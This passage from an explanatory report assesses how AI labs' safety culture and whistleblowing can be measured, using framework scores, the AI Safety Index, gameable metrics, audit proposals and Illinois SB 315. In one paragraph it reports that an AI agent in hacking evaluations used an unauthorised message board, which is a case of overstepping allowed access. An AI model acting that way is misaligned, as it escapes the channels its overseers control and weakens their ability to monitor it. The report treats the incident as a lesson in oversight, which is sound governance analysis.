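Both staff and search tools find obvious faults more easily, so this method tends to overestimate the reporting rate and underestimate how much remains hidden. But labs can search on the necessary scale, as Anthropic did when it searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents during hacking tests.

### Grades based on documents

Outsiders rarely get such data, so published ratings rely mainly on what companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention a practice, and 100% meant it met the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion, then two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and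 the median was 18%.

The chip company NVIDIA scored 75% for risk culture, Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind scored 25%. The other eight companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA received its score for commitments such as holding regular safety drills and interviewing engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic received its score for mandatory security training, and xAI for stating that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

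Several companies did much better on a separate criterion for a "speak-up culture", which mostly rewarded written reporting channels and promises not to retaliate. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, while Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers did the scoring, disclosed that it had contributed to G42's framework.

A company can write down a good practice and not follow it. The evaluation cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. A company can also have good practices that its framework leaves out. OpenAI scored only 25% for speak-up culture because its framework did not include a promise against retaliation, although its separate policy on raising concerns does.

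The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses a wider range of evidence. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies based on public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The institute also scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, such as anonymous channels, deadlines and rights of appeal. The governance grade covers these policies, the company's legal structure and how it has treated people who speak up.

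| Company | Risk culture in framework | Speak-up culture in framework | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 50% | 75% | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | No framework | 0.5 | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework | 0.5 | F |
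| DeepSeek | No framework | No framework | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | No framework | 0.0 | F |

xAI and Google DeepMind almost swap places between the two ratings. xAI's framework promises whistleblower protections, but the Future of Life Institute found little detail to support the promise. Google DeepMind's framework does not mention reporting channels, but Google described its policy in the institute's survey. Both ratings can be accurate about what the assessors read, so anyone who sees only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either company.

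All nine companies scored zero on measuring whether their reporting system works, having it independently certified, and monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so some companies may do these things privately.

Reviewers also found that some companies' records did not match their policies. Meta scored 4.7 for its whistleblowing policy, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitration ruling exposes her to a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Lists of such cases need careful reading because they include disputed claims. One former Google employee in the index said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a tribunal in London dismissed her claims.

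The Future of Life Institute's index includes evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C grade does not reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the October dismissals. The institute acknowledges that focusing on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

### Measures closer to practice

A lab's board, or an auditor with access to its records, could use measures that depend less on what the company has written, though a lab that wanted to look good could game any of them.

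| Measure | What it shows | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | Whether people believe they can speak up | Publish only a company-wide average, which hides frightened teams |
| Time from report to decision | Whether reports reach someone with authority in time | Start the clock late, or close reports without investigating them |
| Share of red-team findings fixed before launch | Whether testers influence the product | Log many trivial findings, or downgrade serious ones |
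| Outcomes for people who reported | Whether speaking up harms careers | Keep their pay and title the same but give them less important work |
| Planted test reports | Whether a concern gets through and receives a sensible response | Warn the people who handle reports |

**Staff surveys.** As an example of good practice, the Future of Life Institute suggests a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But psychological safety varies between teams, so a lab with 1,000 employees could report 85% agreement even if only 6 of its 20 red-teamers agreed. Separate results for each team would show this, though the lab would need to combine very small teams with others to keep answers anonymous. The response rate also matters, because frightened employees may be the least likely to reply. If 55% of staff answer, as in Edmondson's study, and 70% of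 those agree, only about 39% of all staff have said they feel safe.

**Time to a decision** depends heavily on when you start counting. OpenAI stopped its hacking evaluations within about a day of the alert on 19 July 2026, but that was at least seven weeks after an internal team first saw an agent using the unauthorised message board. A fast decision can also be a bad one, as the response to the alert of 27 June showed. It is better to count from the first sighting and to measure the share of reports a lab settles before the launch or training run they concern. Someone independent also needs to read a sample of the decisions.

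A lab whose red team reports 90 minor findings and 10 severe ones can fix only the minor ones and still report that it fixed 90%. To prevent this, the lab can report a separate fix rate for each severity level, using the tester's original grades and listing every later change to a grade. A target of 100% would be a mistake, because testers might stop logging problems that engineers cannot fix.

An auditor can compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues. The numbers will usually be small. If 15% of staff leave in a normal year and 3 of 10 people who raised concerns leave, that is twice the usual rate, but there is about an 18% chance that at least three of the ten would leave even at the normal rate. Combining several years of data helps. Auditors can't track anonymous reporters this way, and some people who raise concerns were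 already planning to leave.

A board committee could ask an auditor to submit realistic but invented concerns through the normal channel, with only one or two people knowing about the test. Because the auditor knows how many reports were submitted, they can measure the share that gets lost. If 14 of 20 reach someone who can act, the channel loses 30%. This tests how a lab handles reports, but not whether its staff would make them. To test that, the auditor could plant a fault in a set of evaluation results and see how many testers report it.

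Planted reports have the most serious side effects. They take time from people who may already be behind, and staff who learn that the company deceived them may trust it less. Worse, someone may dismiss a real warning as another test. A lab can limit these effects by running few tests, revealing each one promptly and never using the results against individuals.

The measures are more useful together. For example, a lab with poor survey results may make decisions quickly only because staff keep the difficult concerns to themselves.

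### What auditors could inspect

In their January 2026 proposal for audits of frontier labs, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole company as well as its models. They want auditors to have secure access to non-public information such as governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff.

With this access, an auditor could check things that outsiders now have to guess. Minutes and recommendations would show how often OpenAI's leaders went against the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Usage records would show whether a safety team received the computing power the company had promised it, which was in dispute when Jan Leike left OpenAI. The auditor could also follow a sample of concerns from the first message to the final decision, and ask the people who raised them whether the record is accurate. The auditor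 has to choose whom to interview, since a company would be tempted to pick contented employees.

Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for software and models, which change quickly. Governance and safety culture change more slowly, so auditors can examine them in depth at intervals, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases.

The proposal also sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. For now, it recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even a good audit of culture in the next few years will therefore depend partly on the company's honesty.

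Like outside testers, auditors who depend on a lab for further work may avoid upsetting it. Under the proposal, they would therefore disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The proposal also calls for standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they inspect.

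Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law's value for judging safety culture will depend on how far auditors look beyond paperwork. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version scored in the 12-company evaluation, committed to outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer limited in this way could approve a lab where managers press testers to downgrade serious faults. The experts behind the AI Safety Index also warned that laws such as SB 315 will matter only if authorities enforce them rigorously.

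The index's summary of SB 315, written before the bill became law in July 2026, also lists protection against retaliation and an anonymous channel with monthly updates, as in California's SB 53. If the final law includes those provisions, they will create dated records of how a lab handled each concern, which an auditor could check.

### Labs about which almost nothing is public

Outsiders have almost no evidence about the safety cultures of DeepSeek and Z.ai in China or Mistral in France. None of the three has published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but gives no details. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

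The institute also found no public reports of retaliation, leaks or disputes over confidentiality agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some of its reviewers credited the companies for this, while others thought there was too little evidence to judge. The second view is safer, for the same reason that lab B's 20 reports do not make it the better lab. A company may have no known whistleblowers because it treats staff well, because journalists rarely cover it, or because staff are afraid to speak. Staff in China would have particular reason for caution, since the institute found no legal framework there for protecting whistleblowers, especially on AI safety.
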